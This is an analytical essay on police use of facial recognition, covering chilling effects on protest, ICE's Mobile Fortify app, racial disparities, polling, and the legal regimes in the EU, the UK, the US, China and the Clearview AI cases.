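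In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Russian police didn't have to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin couldn't prove they had used it. The judges concluded that the police had used it, partly because nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly and the government didn't expressly deny it. The judges warned that using the technology against peaceful protesters could deter others, and awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages.

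The software identified Glukhin correctly, and it made an oppressive law easy to enforce against a man who had endangered nobody. We can't tell from his case how many other people stayed away from protests afterwards.

In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, published a survey of over 1,000 Londoners. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. The share who would actually stay away is probably lower, because people often don't do what they tell pollsters they would do.

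The best evidence on how surveillance affects actual behaviour concerns internet monitoring rather than facial recognition. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) counted visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Visits had been rising, but they dropped immediately after the leaks and then kept declining. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, so this looks like a chilling effect, though some readers may have lost interest in the topics.

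Protesters may react differently, since many want to be seen and some post their own pictures. But immigrants and public employees may have more to lose from a record of attending a protest than from a record of what they read.

A lawsuit in the United States describes how Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old Minnesotan, stopped observing immigration agents because she feared arrest. According to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), she was following cars that she believed belonged to agents on 10 January 2026 when a Border Patrol agent got out, addressed her by name, told her that he had facial recognition and threatened to arrest her if she got in the way again. Three days later the government cancelled her membership of a scheme for faster airport checks.

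The threat of arrest alone might have stopped her, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the face scan. Thousands of people gathered in Minneapolis that month after a federal agent killed Renee Good, an observer, so surveillance didn't stop protest there. Minnesota officials allege in another lawsuit that agents' methods make people afraid to appear in public at all, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*.

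The usual reply in Britain is that people have lived with street cameras for decades and that the police look only for wanted people. Some people may also feel safer, and go out more, if they know the cameras are there. This is plausible for a shopping street but less convincing for a march, where a watchlist could include people the police know only as activists. The worry isn't limited to the left, since live recognition was in use at the far-right "Unite the Kingdom" protest in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London police transparency push raises more facial recognition concerns*.

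Live facial recognition probably deters some people in Britain from attending public events, but the size of this chilling effect is unknown. Police could measure it at ordinary events fairly easily by announcing live recognition at a random half of a season's football matches or town festivals and comparing attendance. In countries that punish peaceful protest, the objection holds even without a precise figure.

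### How uses spread

Governments usually introduce facial recognition by talking about murderers, terrorists and missing children. Critics argue that people can't easily judge what they are agreeing to from these first uses. Once an agency has the cameras and the database, adding a new use costs very little and looks like a small step from the last, so the agency can end up with a system that nobody would have approved at the start.

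The argument works only if some of the later uses are harmful and the rules fail to stop them. Later uses can also be beneficial. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes how live recognition in South Wales found a missing 14-year-old girl at high risk of sexual exploitation, and nobody should mind if a system bought to catch robbers is used to find missing children. Lawmakers can permit searches for murderers while forbidding searches for protesters. But Mobile Fortify, the phone app that American immigration agents use, may well meet both conditions.

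The app runs its searches on NEC software at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and can also capture fingerprints. It returns possible matches with biographical details, and Cox (2026) explains in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that it also shows whether the person has been ordered to leave the country. The app relies on a CBP platform built to assess travellers and cargo. EPIC's complaint, Cox's reporting and the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* show how the technology moved away from the border.

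| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | DHS bars the use of facial recognition to target people "solely for exercising their Constitutional rights" |
| February 2025 | DHS removes that directive from its website |
| May 2025 | Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) start using Mobile Fortify |
| January 2026 | A memo tells agents in Minneapolis and St Paul to collect images and identifications of "agitators" and protesters |
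| April 2026 | ICE tells a congressman that it collects biometric information even from people it doesn't arrest |
| June 2026 | An internal document reveals a plan to give local police a second app |

The second app would search hundreds of millions of images to check a person's immigration status, and more than a thousand local agencies could get it. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access to an ICE face-scanning app that month.

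Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that federal agents have used facial recognition in the field more than 100,000 times. According to EPIC, the CBP platform typically keeps records for 15 years. An observer in Maine alleges that when she asked an agent why he was recording her, he replied, "we have a nice little database", and said she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

The department defends the app by saying that agents often have to identify people quickly with little information. In its April letter, ICE added that it gathers information on protesters who may be obstructing its work. Some people who follow agents may be obstructing them, and agents need a way to identify those people. But that need can't justify collecting pictures of everyone who films an arrest from the pavement, which is a protected activity in the United States.

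The department also deployed the app before it had finished checking it. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that agents were using it while ICE was still assessing its impact. The department's AI inventory also listed testing, training and an appeal process as "in-progress". Federal rules required agencies to finish such work on high-impact systems by 3 April or stop using them. DHS generally filled in the gaps for its high-impact systems only in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

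Courts haven't settled whether surveillance of protesters is lawful. Two observers in Maine sued on behalf of everyone who peacefully watches or records immigration operations there (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Hilton v. Noem*). In March 2026 Judge John Woodcock refused an emergency order against the government because the observers had too little evidence at that stage (Bloomberg Law, *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection*, 2026). He also wrote that the complaint "raises serious constitutional issues" (quoted in Mealey's, *TRO Denied In Putative Class Suit Over Government’s Biometric Data Collection*, 2026). EPIC and three observers, including Cleland, filed their own case in July.

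Whatever the courts decide, the 2023 directive is good evidence that internal rules can't be relied on. It forbade targeting people for protesting and ruled out "wide-scale monitoring". It lasted 17 months and disappeared within a month of a new president taking office, without a vote in Congress. Internal rules usually matter most when a department's leaders want to withdraw them, and the leaders can do so whenever they like.

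Expansion in Britain has been milder. The Metropolitan Police's pilot of handheld facial recognition became public in February 2026 only because Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, questioned the mayor about it. At the time, the force still said on its website that it didn't use the technology, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). The pilot has a budget of about £763,000, or roughly £7,600 per device. Big Brother Watch noted that 100 officers were using the app by 20 November.

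Handheld searches are mainly for people who can't or won't give their identity, according to POST. They may save some people a trip to the police station, as the mayor argued. But because a check now takes seconds, officers could also become readier to check people they would previously have left alone. Counting successful identifications would not show this, but the pilot can test it if the force records the reason for every scan, the person's ethnicity and whether an arrest would otherwise have followed.

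Other forces are moving the same way. Merseyside Police put a similar app on 125 officers' phones in one area, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*. The Home Office denies that it plans to introduce handheld searches nationally, but its new national matching service will be able to support them. The denial can be true, but once the service exists, going national will take only a change of policy, and uses tend to spread this way.

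Live recognition has spread to less serious matters. The Metropolitan Police want to extend it to every London borough to catch the city's "most harmful offenders", but thieves on e-bikes are apparently targets too, according to Biometric Update's *London Police facial recognition expansion casts wide net*. Of the 2,067 correct alerts in London in the year to September 2025, 962 led to arrests, so more than half did not. Some of the people identified but not arrested were under court conditions, such as registered sex offenders. Checking on them can be worthwhile, but it is a wider purpose than catching wanted criminals. The Home Office's immigration officers also plan to use live recognition more at ports.

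None of this resembles a register of protesters. But Chaggar's complaint that pilots "quietly become permanent fixtures" fits the force's record, since its live trials of 2016 to 2019 turned into routine use. Anyone asked to approve a pilot should assume it will become permanent.

### Unequal burdens without unequal errors

Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups steal from shops, and cameras record them all clearly. Because of past arrests, police already hold pictures of 50 of the thieves from the first group and 20 from the second. Perfect software would identify those 50 and those 20. Everyone identified would be guilty, but thieves in the first group would be two and a half times as likely to be caught. The new arrests would also give police more pictures of the first group, while most thieves in the second would remain unknown to them.

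A gap of that size is realistic, because Black people make up about 10% of those arrested in England and Wales and 4% of the population. Some of those arrests led to no charge, like the one that put Alvi Choudhury's picture in the database.

Where police place cameras can matter just as much. Police ran 24 live operations in Croydon in six months, or about 48 a year. A resident who passed the cameras twice during each one would be scanned about 100 times a year. At London's rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces, the resident would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of a false alert each year. A visitor who passed once would have a 1 in 300,000 chance, so the resident's risk is 100 times higher even though the software treats both people identically.

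There are two good replies to the objection that scanning some groups more than others is unfair. First, a thief has no right to escape because another thief did, so the unfairness may be a reason to catch more thieves from the groups scanned less, rather than fewer from the groups scanned more. Second, police put cameras where crime is high, and the victims there often belong to the same groups as the people being scanned. Moving the cameras to quiet suburbs would spread the burden more evenly but protect fewer people.

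These replies work if the watchlist and the camera sites follow crime, but not if the list reflects earlier police habits, such as stopping Black men more often for possessing drugs that white people use just as much. To tell which is true, researchers need to compare the people on the watchlist with everyone wanted for the same offences, rather than with local residents. If 10% of both groups are Black in a county where 3% of residents are, the police have added people to the list even-handedly, and any unfairness arose earlier, in arrests or in court.

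Bland and Verrey's Cambridge research on Essex Police examined both who appears on the force's watchlists and how well the cameras recognised people, Biometric Update reported. Both need studying because the number of people stopped from any group depends on how many of them are on the watchlist and how often the cameras recognise them. In Essex the cameras also seemed better at recognising Black people, so even a watchlist that matched the wanted population exactly would have led to too many stops of Black people. Officers build a new watchlist for each deployment, so one study can't keep the lists fair for long. To do that, Essex Police would have to start recording the ethnicity of everyone they add.

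London's false alerts show how hard it can be to separate the causes. Ten people were wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, and Big Brother Watch points out that eight of them (80%) were Black, compared with about 14% of Londoners. Even if half the people passing the cameras had been Black, a system equally likely to wrongly flag anyone would have flagged eight or more Black people out of ten only about 5% of the time. The choice of camera sites may have contributed to the disparity, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

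In a 2022 comparison of 1,136 American cities, Johnson and colleagues found wider racial gaps in arrests where police used facial recognition. They suggested that biased software, officers' trust in it and officers' own prejudices might reinforce one another. But cities that already had wide gaps may have been more likely to buy the software.

The study that followed 268 cities over time had the stronger design, and it found no added disparity for violent crime. Both results could be right if the extra disparity comes from minor offences, where police have more choice about whom to pursue. Researchers could check this by comparing arrests for theft and drugs in the same cities before and after those cities bought the software. If the disparity does come from minor offences, police could remove much of it by limiting searches to serious crimes.

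### A ban or regulated use

The American law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger made the most influential case for a ban in a 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. They argue that people can leave a phone at home but can't easily hide or change their face. Cameras are already widespread, and governments hold named photographs of most adults, so a state can build mass surveillance from what it already has.

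Hartzog and Selinger don't think ordinary rules can contain facial recognition. They argue that requiring consent or a warrant makes the technology look respectable, that agencies come to depend on it, and that the limits then loosen. They want it banned before that happens. Guariglia, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also wants to ban police use, whether or not the software is accurate.

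The fate of the 2023 DHS directive supports what advocates of a ban predict about rules, but politicians can repeal a ban too. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it for investigating violent crime in 2022. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that police there had also been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which the 2022 rules didn't appear to allow. Advocates of a ban can argue that a limited permission quickly turned into mass scanning, while their opponents can reply that the ban itself lasted less than two years.

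A ban has two practical advantages over detailed rules. It's easier to enforce because any search breaks it, whereas under rules an outsider has to find out why an officer ran a particular search. It also leaves a city without the contracts, cameras and trained staff, so a new government that wanted to watch protesters would need time to set them up.

A complete ban would deprive police of the good uses of facial recognition along with the bad ones. It would have ruled out the search that identified the abuser in the 2019 Las Vegas case. Hartzog and Selinger would presumably accept losses like that to avoid a much larger danger. This is a reasonable position for somebody who thinks the danger is likely, though people who trust their courts and legislature to enforce limits would find it hard to accept.

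The uses differ so much that one answer for all of them seems wrong. A search for one suspect after a serious crime exposes few passers-by to scanning, and the police can record the reason. Scanning a protest exposes everyone there and may deter people who have done nothing wrong from attending. A phone that searches a national identity database lets one officer identify almost anybody and leaves little for a supervisor to review. The case for a ban is strong for protest scanning and for handheld searches of national identity databases. It is weak for retrospective searches in serious cases, and live scanning with a short watchlist falls somewhere in between.

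### What public support can justify

Most people in Britain support police use of facial recognition. According to POST, Home Office research in 2025 found that 64% of the public were in favour and 11% against. King's College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner got similar results. Americans are less sure. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 46% thought widespread police use would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% weren't sure.

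Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns about live recognition, including errors, racial bias and privacy. This is consistent with the Home Office's result, since someone can support the technology and still worry about it. Many supporters in the Home Office's research may well have had such worries, because the public's main concerns there were misuse and data security.

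Survey answers also depend heavily on the use the question describes. In the London Policing Ethics Panel's 2019 survey, 57% found police use of live recognition acceptable, but 83% did when the question was about finding serious offenders. If a minister quotes general support to defend scanning for shoplifters or protesters, that figure does not show that the public accepts those uses.

Majority support does give an elected government a good reason to spend money on facial recognition instead of another lawful way of catching criminals. It also refutes the claim that police are forcing the technology on a hostile public. Majority opposition would have been a serious problem for British police, who say they work by consent.

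Majority support can't justify putting the burden on a minority. In a typical national survey of 1,000 people, about 40 would be Black. If all of them objected, they would make up only 4 percentage points of the 11% opposed, and the result would still be 64% in favour. People who never pass a camera can also support facial recognition without being scanned themselves. Rights to protest and worship exist partly to protect unpopular people from majorities, so a poll can't settle whether police may scan a march or a mosque.

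A more useful survey would ask people who live near the cameras about particular uses, and report the answers by age and ethnic group. Croydon would be a good place to start, because its residents have been scanned often enough to be familiar with the technology.

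## What the law permits and forbids

Few legal systems ban police facial recognition outright or leave its use entirely to the police. Most regulate only some parts of a search, so two laws that seem equally strict can permit very different uses.

| What the law controls | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | EU police may scan crowds only to find certain victims and suspects or to stop certain threats | Searching recordings afterwards is much easier |
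| Place | London police may scan crowds in crime hotspots | The police define the hotspots |
| Database | EU law bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the web | The best-known company that does this is American |
| Accuracy | Virginia police need software that scored at least 98% in a federal test | The score leaves out false matches |
| Human decision | The EU will require two people to confirm a match | The second may simply agree with the first |
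| Use in court | Maryland police can't rely on a match alone to justify an arrest | A lineup can repeat the software's mistake |

### The European Union's ban on live scanning

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most detailed rules. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, which includes live facial recognition. The ban also covers scans with a short delay, so police can't avoid it by waiting a few moments before they run the search. It has three exceptions:

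1. Police may look for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
2. They may act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. They may look for suspects and convicted offenders in 16 categories of crime, including murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

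These exceptions apply only in member states that pass their own laws allowing them, and a state can allow all, some or none. Police then have to assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, they need approval from a court or an independent authority, with limits on when and where they can scan and whom they can look for. In an emergency, they can start scanning first and apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

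The EU's rules would forbid much of what British police do with live facial recognition. Police in Croydon could still have looked for the man wanted for rape, but probably not for the man wanted for voyeurism, which isn't on the EU's list of crimes. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, live recognition led police to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrest seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office. The EU's exceptions don't cover scanning a crowd to check on people who aren't suspected of a new crime, so under its rules police would not have made those seven arrests or stopped the other 79 people.

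### Looser rules for recordings, and none for armies

The Act treats retrospective searches as high-risk but does not ban them. Police will need approval, either beforehand or within 48 hours, to search recordings for somebody they already suspect. They will not need it to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. This exemption covers the most common kind of search, in which a detective has an image from a shop camera but doesn't know the person's name.

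Even then, police will need a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person before they can search, and they will have to record each search in the case file. They won't be able to take a decision that harms somebody legally based on a match alone. Two trained people will have to confirm each match separately, although a country can drop this requirement for its police if it considers it disproportionate.

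These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to police facial recognition, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, European police searching recordings have to follow only any rules their own country adds and data protection law, which allows them to process biometric data when "strictly necessary". The ban on live scanning stays in force.

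The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Armies have to follow the law of armed conflict instead. If police borrow an army's system for a criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use. The national security exemption is probably the bigger loophole, because a government that wants to watch its critics can call them a threat.

Hungary shows why the distinction between live and retrospective searches matters. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act. But Hungarian police send still pictures to a state forensic institute for comparison, so the government could reply that the searches aren't live. A marcher fined a week later is hardly better off than one identified on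 the spot. Human rights law offers better protection here than the AI Act, because the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the protester in *Glukhin v. Russia* even though police had started from pictures posted online.

### Why South Wales Police lost in 2020

British courts have mainly asked whether police have clear enough rules. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after it used facial recognition cameras near him while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully.

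First, the rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the cameras. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with the right to a private life only "in accordance with the law", and a rule that lets officers do almost anything doesn't meet that test. Second, the force's data protection assessment was inadequate because it assumed there was no such problem. Third, the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, and the court held that this didn't excuse the police from checking.

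The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were disproportionate, so police could fix the problem by writing a better policy and testing the software. South Wales Police later resumed scanning crowds. The third reason has probably done the most good, because it gave forces a legal reason to commission tests such as Mansfield's, which supplied much of the best public evidence on British systems.

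### The challenge to London's police

In February 2024 cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people affected by violence. The software had confused him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers held him for more than 20 minutes and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

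Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024, arguing that it still gave officers too much freedom. Two judges unanimously dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of the judgment, lists the three uses that the policy permits: scanning faces at hotspots for crime or missing people, protecting major events and important sites, and looking for somebody where intelligence suggests they are likely to be.

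The hotspots matter most, because they allow routine scanning of shopping streets. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that police divide London into hexagons and score each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if it scores in the top quarter for its local command unit, one of the force's areas of London. Police also draw on "operational experience". The claimants considered this too subjective, but the judges accepted it because it meant the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

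This does limit officers, but because it ranks each area against its neighbours, every command unit always has hotspots, however little crime there is. If crime halved evenly across London, the map would stay the same. A fixed minimum level of crime would tie the cameras much more closely to need.

Big Brother Watch says the definition lets police use the cameras across the vast majority of London. The hexagons alone don't support that, since only a quarter of them qualify. But the qualifying hexagons could hold well over a quarter of the people out on a given day, because stations and shopping streets attract both crowds and thieves. The judges refused to admit the claimants' expert reports on how widely police could use the cameras, because the case was about whether the policy was lawful.

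The court decided less than either side's publicity suggests. The claimants didn't argue that the scans were disproportionate, so, as Page notes, the court did not consider whether they were necessary. It also didn't decide whether police discriminate in choosing sites, a point the claimants had barely argued. The judges accepted that police might have used the same watchlist in two different places, but this concerned how officers applied the policy, not the policy itself. They also called the question of permanent cameras "speculation", although police were already running them in Croydon. Someone scanned there every week could bring a stronger case.

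Thompson has said he intends to appeal. Although the lawsuit failed, it had some effect. After it began, the force reviewed its earlier policy and accepted that parts of it could be read as permissive. The new policy removed victims, people at "risk of harm" and associates of wanted people from the categories that police could put on watchlists. The force also paid Thompson a settlement, but the amount is not public.

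### Britain's promised statute

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition in Britain, so police rely on common law, general legislation and their own policies. The government set out to change this with the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which closed on 12 February 2026. The government promised to respond within 12 weeks but took 38. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, and didn't treat them as representative of the public.

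The Home Office published its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), on 4 November. Ministers plan to use a Police Reform Bill to give police and other public bodies in England and Wales specific powers and duties. One independent body would take over the work of the existing watchdogs and check compliance. Police would have to use software independently tested for bias and follow a statutory code, while businesses would get a separate code.

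The proposed limit on live scanning looks weak. Police could scan only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area", but with 2,000 local people on a watchlist, they could believe that of almost any town centre on a Saturday. The limit would stop police from scanning a village at random but would hardly affect the operations they already run. If ministers want to keep the technology for serious crimes, they need to list the crimes, as the EU has done.

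The new watchdog's main penalty would also be slow. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, so a judge would step in after the problem had appeared. EU police normally need approval before they scan anybody. JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform charity, wants independent approval before each live use and would allow searches of passport and driving licence pictures only as a last resort. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), by the civil liberties group Liberty, proposes a system modelled partly on the AI Act.

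Outside approval could slow police down in an emergency such as a kidnapping, but an exception like the EU's would deal with that. Most live deployments are not emergencies, since officers plan them in advance. Britain already has an independent office that approves most police requests for phone records, so it wouldn't have to invent the procedure.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, supports the plan but has asked for much more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each technology is acceptable, how the government will measure necessity, and whether the new body will have enough money. Ministers hadn't yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. Meanwhile, police can keep expanding their use of facial recognition under the old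 rules, as they did in London with a trial of phone searches, which Privacy International (2026) publicised ten days after his statement.

Scottish police don't use live facial recognition yet, so Scotland could pass a law to govern it first. That would be a better order, because it is much easier to refuse police a power before they have bought the equipment. Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, has renewed his call for such a law (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*).

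### The United States: a city ban, a warrant and a limit on arrests

No general federal statute controls when American police may use facial recognition, though several bills before Congress would change that. The Facial Recognition Act of 2025 would require NIST to test police systems for accuracy and bias every year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Another bill would stop the federal government from using the technology to verify people's identities. In February 2026 a group of Democrats led by Senator Edward Markey proposed banning immigration agents from using it.

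States and cities have instead set their own rules, which vary widely. In 2020 Boston banned its police from using facial recognition or asking anyone else to run a search for them. They may still use evidence from a search that another agency ran on its own initiative. The exception seems sensible, since detectives can't be expected to ignore a murder suspect's name, but it gives them a reason not to ask where a tip came from.

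Washington State allows most facial recognition searches. Its police need a warrant to identify people in real time or track somebody persistently, except in an emergency. A court can also approve a search for a missing person. Police don't need a warrant for an ordinary search using a picture from a shop camera. They can't use a match as the only basis for probable cause, and they have to tell defendants before trial that they used the software. Colorado has a similar rule on warrants. Both states also require public agencies to publish accountability reports and test their systems.

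Since October 2024 Maryland has limited police facial recognition searches to a list of mostly serious crimes and banned live identification. A match can help to justify an arrest only if police also have independent evidence. A federal judge applied a similar rule in Kentucky, but Maryland's is written into statute, so detectives can know it before a case reaches court. Unlike Indiana's law, Maryland's doesn't rule out using a lineup as the independent evidence.

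Boston forbids a detective from running a facial recognition search on a clear picture of a shoplifter. Washington allows the search without a warrant, and Maryland allows it only for certain offences. Boston and Maryland would forbid scanning a crowd for a murderer, while Washington could allow it with a warrant. Maryland's rule seems the best of the three for retrospective searches, because it limits them to cases that justify the risk and also controls what happens after a match.

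In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without specific permission from the state legislature. A year later it replaced that rule with a list of permitted uses. Police can use only software with a true positive rate of at least 98% in a NIST test, and they may not cite a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause. A defendant can still use a match to show innocence.

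Nearly all good software meets Virginia's 98% requirement on good pictures, and the requirement sets no limit on false positives. In the British tests, Cognitec's software passed 98% at a threshold that produced large racial gaps in false positives. Virginia also requires "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups but doesn't define "minimal". A better law would set a maximum false positive rate for every group, measured at the threshold and database size that police use.

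Other restrictions have ended or weakened. New Orleans loosened its ban after two years. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, though Oregon and New Hampshire still have such bans. Local rules don't bind federal agents, so immigration agents in Boston can scan faces even though city police can't.

### China restricts businesses more than police

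China introduced national rules on facial recognition on 1 June 2025 that protect people against companies. A business that relies on consent to collect face data generally has to get that consent separately. Businesses also have to offer another way to verify identity if one would work, and they can't put facial recognition cameras in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. Any organisation that stores face data on at least 100,000 people has to register with the authorities.

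China's rules are much looser for the state than for companies. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs, but police don't need a judge's approval or a suspect in a serious crime to use them. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped write the rules. A resident of Shanghai may therefore find it easier to stop a gym from scanning faces than to stop the police.

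### What the rulings did to Clearview

Several European regulators have found that Clearview AI broke data protection law by copying people's pictures without a legal basis.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million, still in dispute |

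Clearview's fines in euros alone come to €95.7 million, several times its annual revenue. They would have ruined the company if regulators could have collected them, but it has no office in the EU and says EU law doesn't apply to it.

The British case depends on the same question. Data protection law reaches a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, but a higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. Clearview is still contesting the case and denies that its searches amount to monitoring. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company also says an order to delete data could end its business. The company may be exaggerating, but it presumably can't tell which of its billions of faces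 belong to people in Britain. If so, deletion threatens it much more than a fine does.

American lawsuits have had more effect on whom Clearview sells to. To settle a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law in 2022, it agreed not to give most private companies in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to sell to anybody in Illinois, including the police, for five years. It had already left Canada in 2020 during an investigation there.

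Clearview has kept collecting faces, however. It had about three billion pictures in early 2020 and now claims to have between 50 and 70 billion, so the rulings have changed who can search the database more than whose faces are in it. A second American settlement, which a judge approved in March 2025, may even reward growth. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the people whose faces it had taken received a claim to 23% of the company, which will be worth more if the company does well.

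Regulators have had more success acting against Clearview's customers than against the company itself. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview unlawfully. The fine was a small fraction of those against the company, but the Swedish police couldn't ignore it. The AI Act's ban on databases built by indiscriminate copying should make such cases easier, because a European police force can no longer argue that only its supplier did anything wrong.

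### How police get round the rules

Police can avoid a ban on facial recognition by asking another agency to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches after the city's ban. Police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. San Francisco's police said their requests had produced no matches.

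Managers sometimes don't know that their staff use other organisations' facial recognition systems. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, looked at 14 federal agencies that used such systems in criminal investigations. Thirteen didn't track which ones their staff used. One agency first told the auditors that its staff used none, then polled them and found that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

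British police have been slow to obey rulings about custody pictures. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping pictures of people who had never been convicted was unlawful. Fourteen years later, inspectors were still finding forces with pictures they should have deleted, any of which could lead to a wrongful arrest like Alvi Choudhury's.

Audits have found problems, but often late. The Information Commissioner's audit revealed that Essex Police had paused scanning, but it came out about seven months after the pause began. Webster has seen forces operate differently at recent live deployments, which suggests that national guidance alone doesn't make them consistent. In the EU, outsiders will have trouble checking compliance because police register their systems in a non-public part of the database.

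A ban on facial recognition, or a list of crimes for which police may use it, can be enforced only if somebody can see the searches. The software could require a case number, an offence and the name of the officer who wanted the result, even if that officer works for another force. An independent auditor could then compare a random sample of searches with the case files. This could catch a San Francisco detective who asked a neighbouring force to run a search, provided that the auditor could also inspect that force's log.
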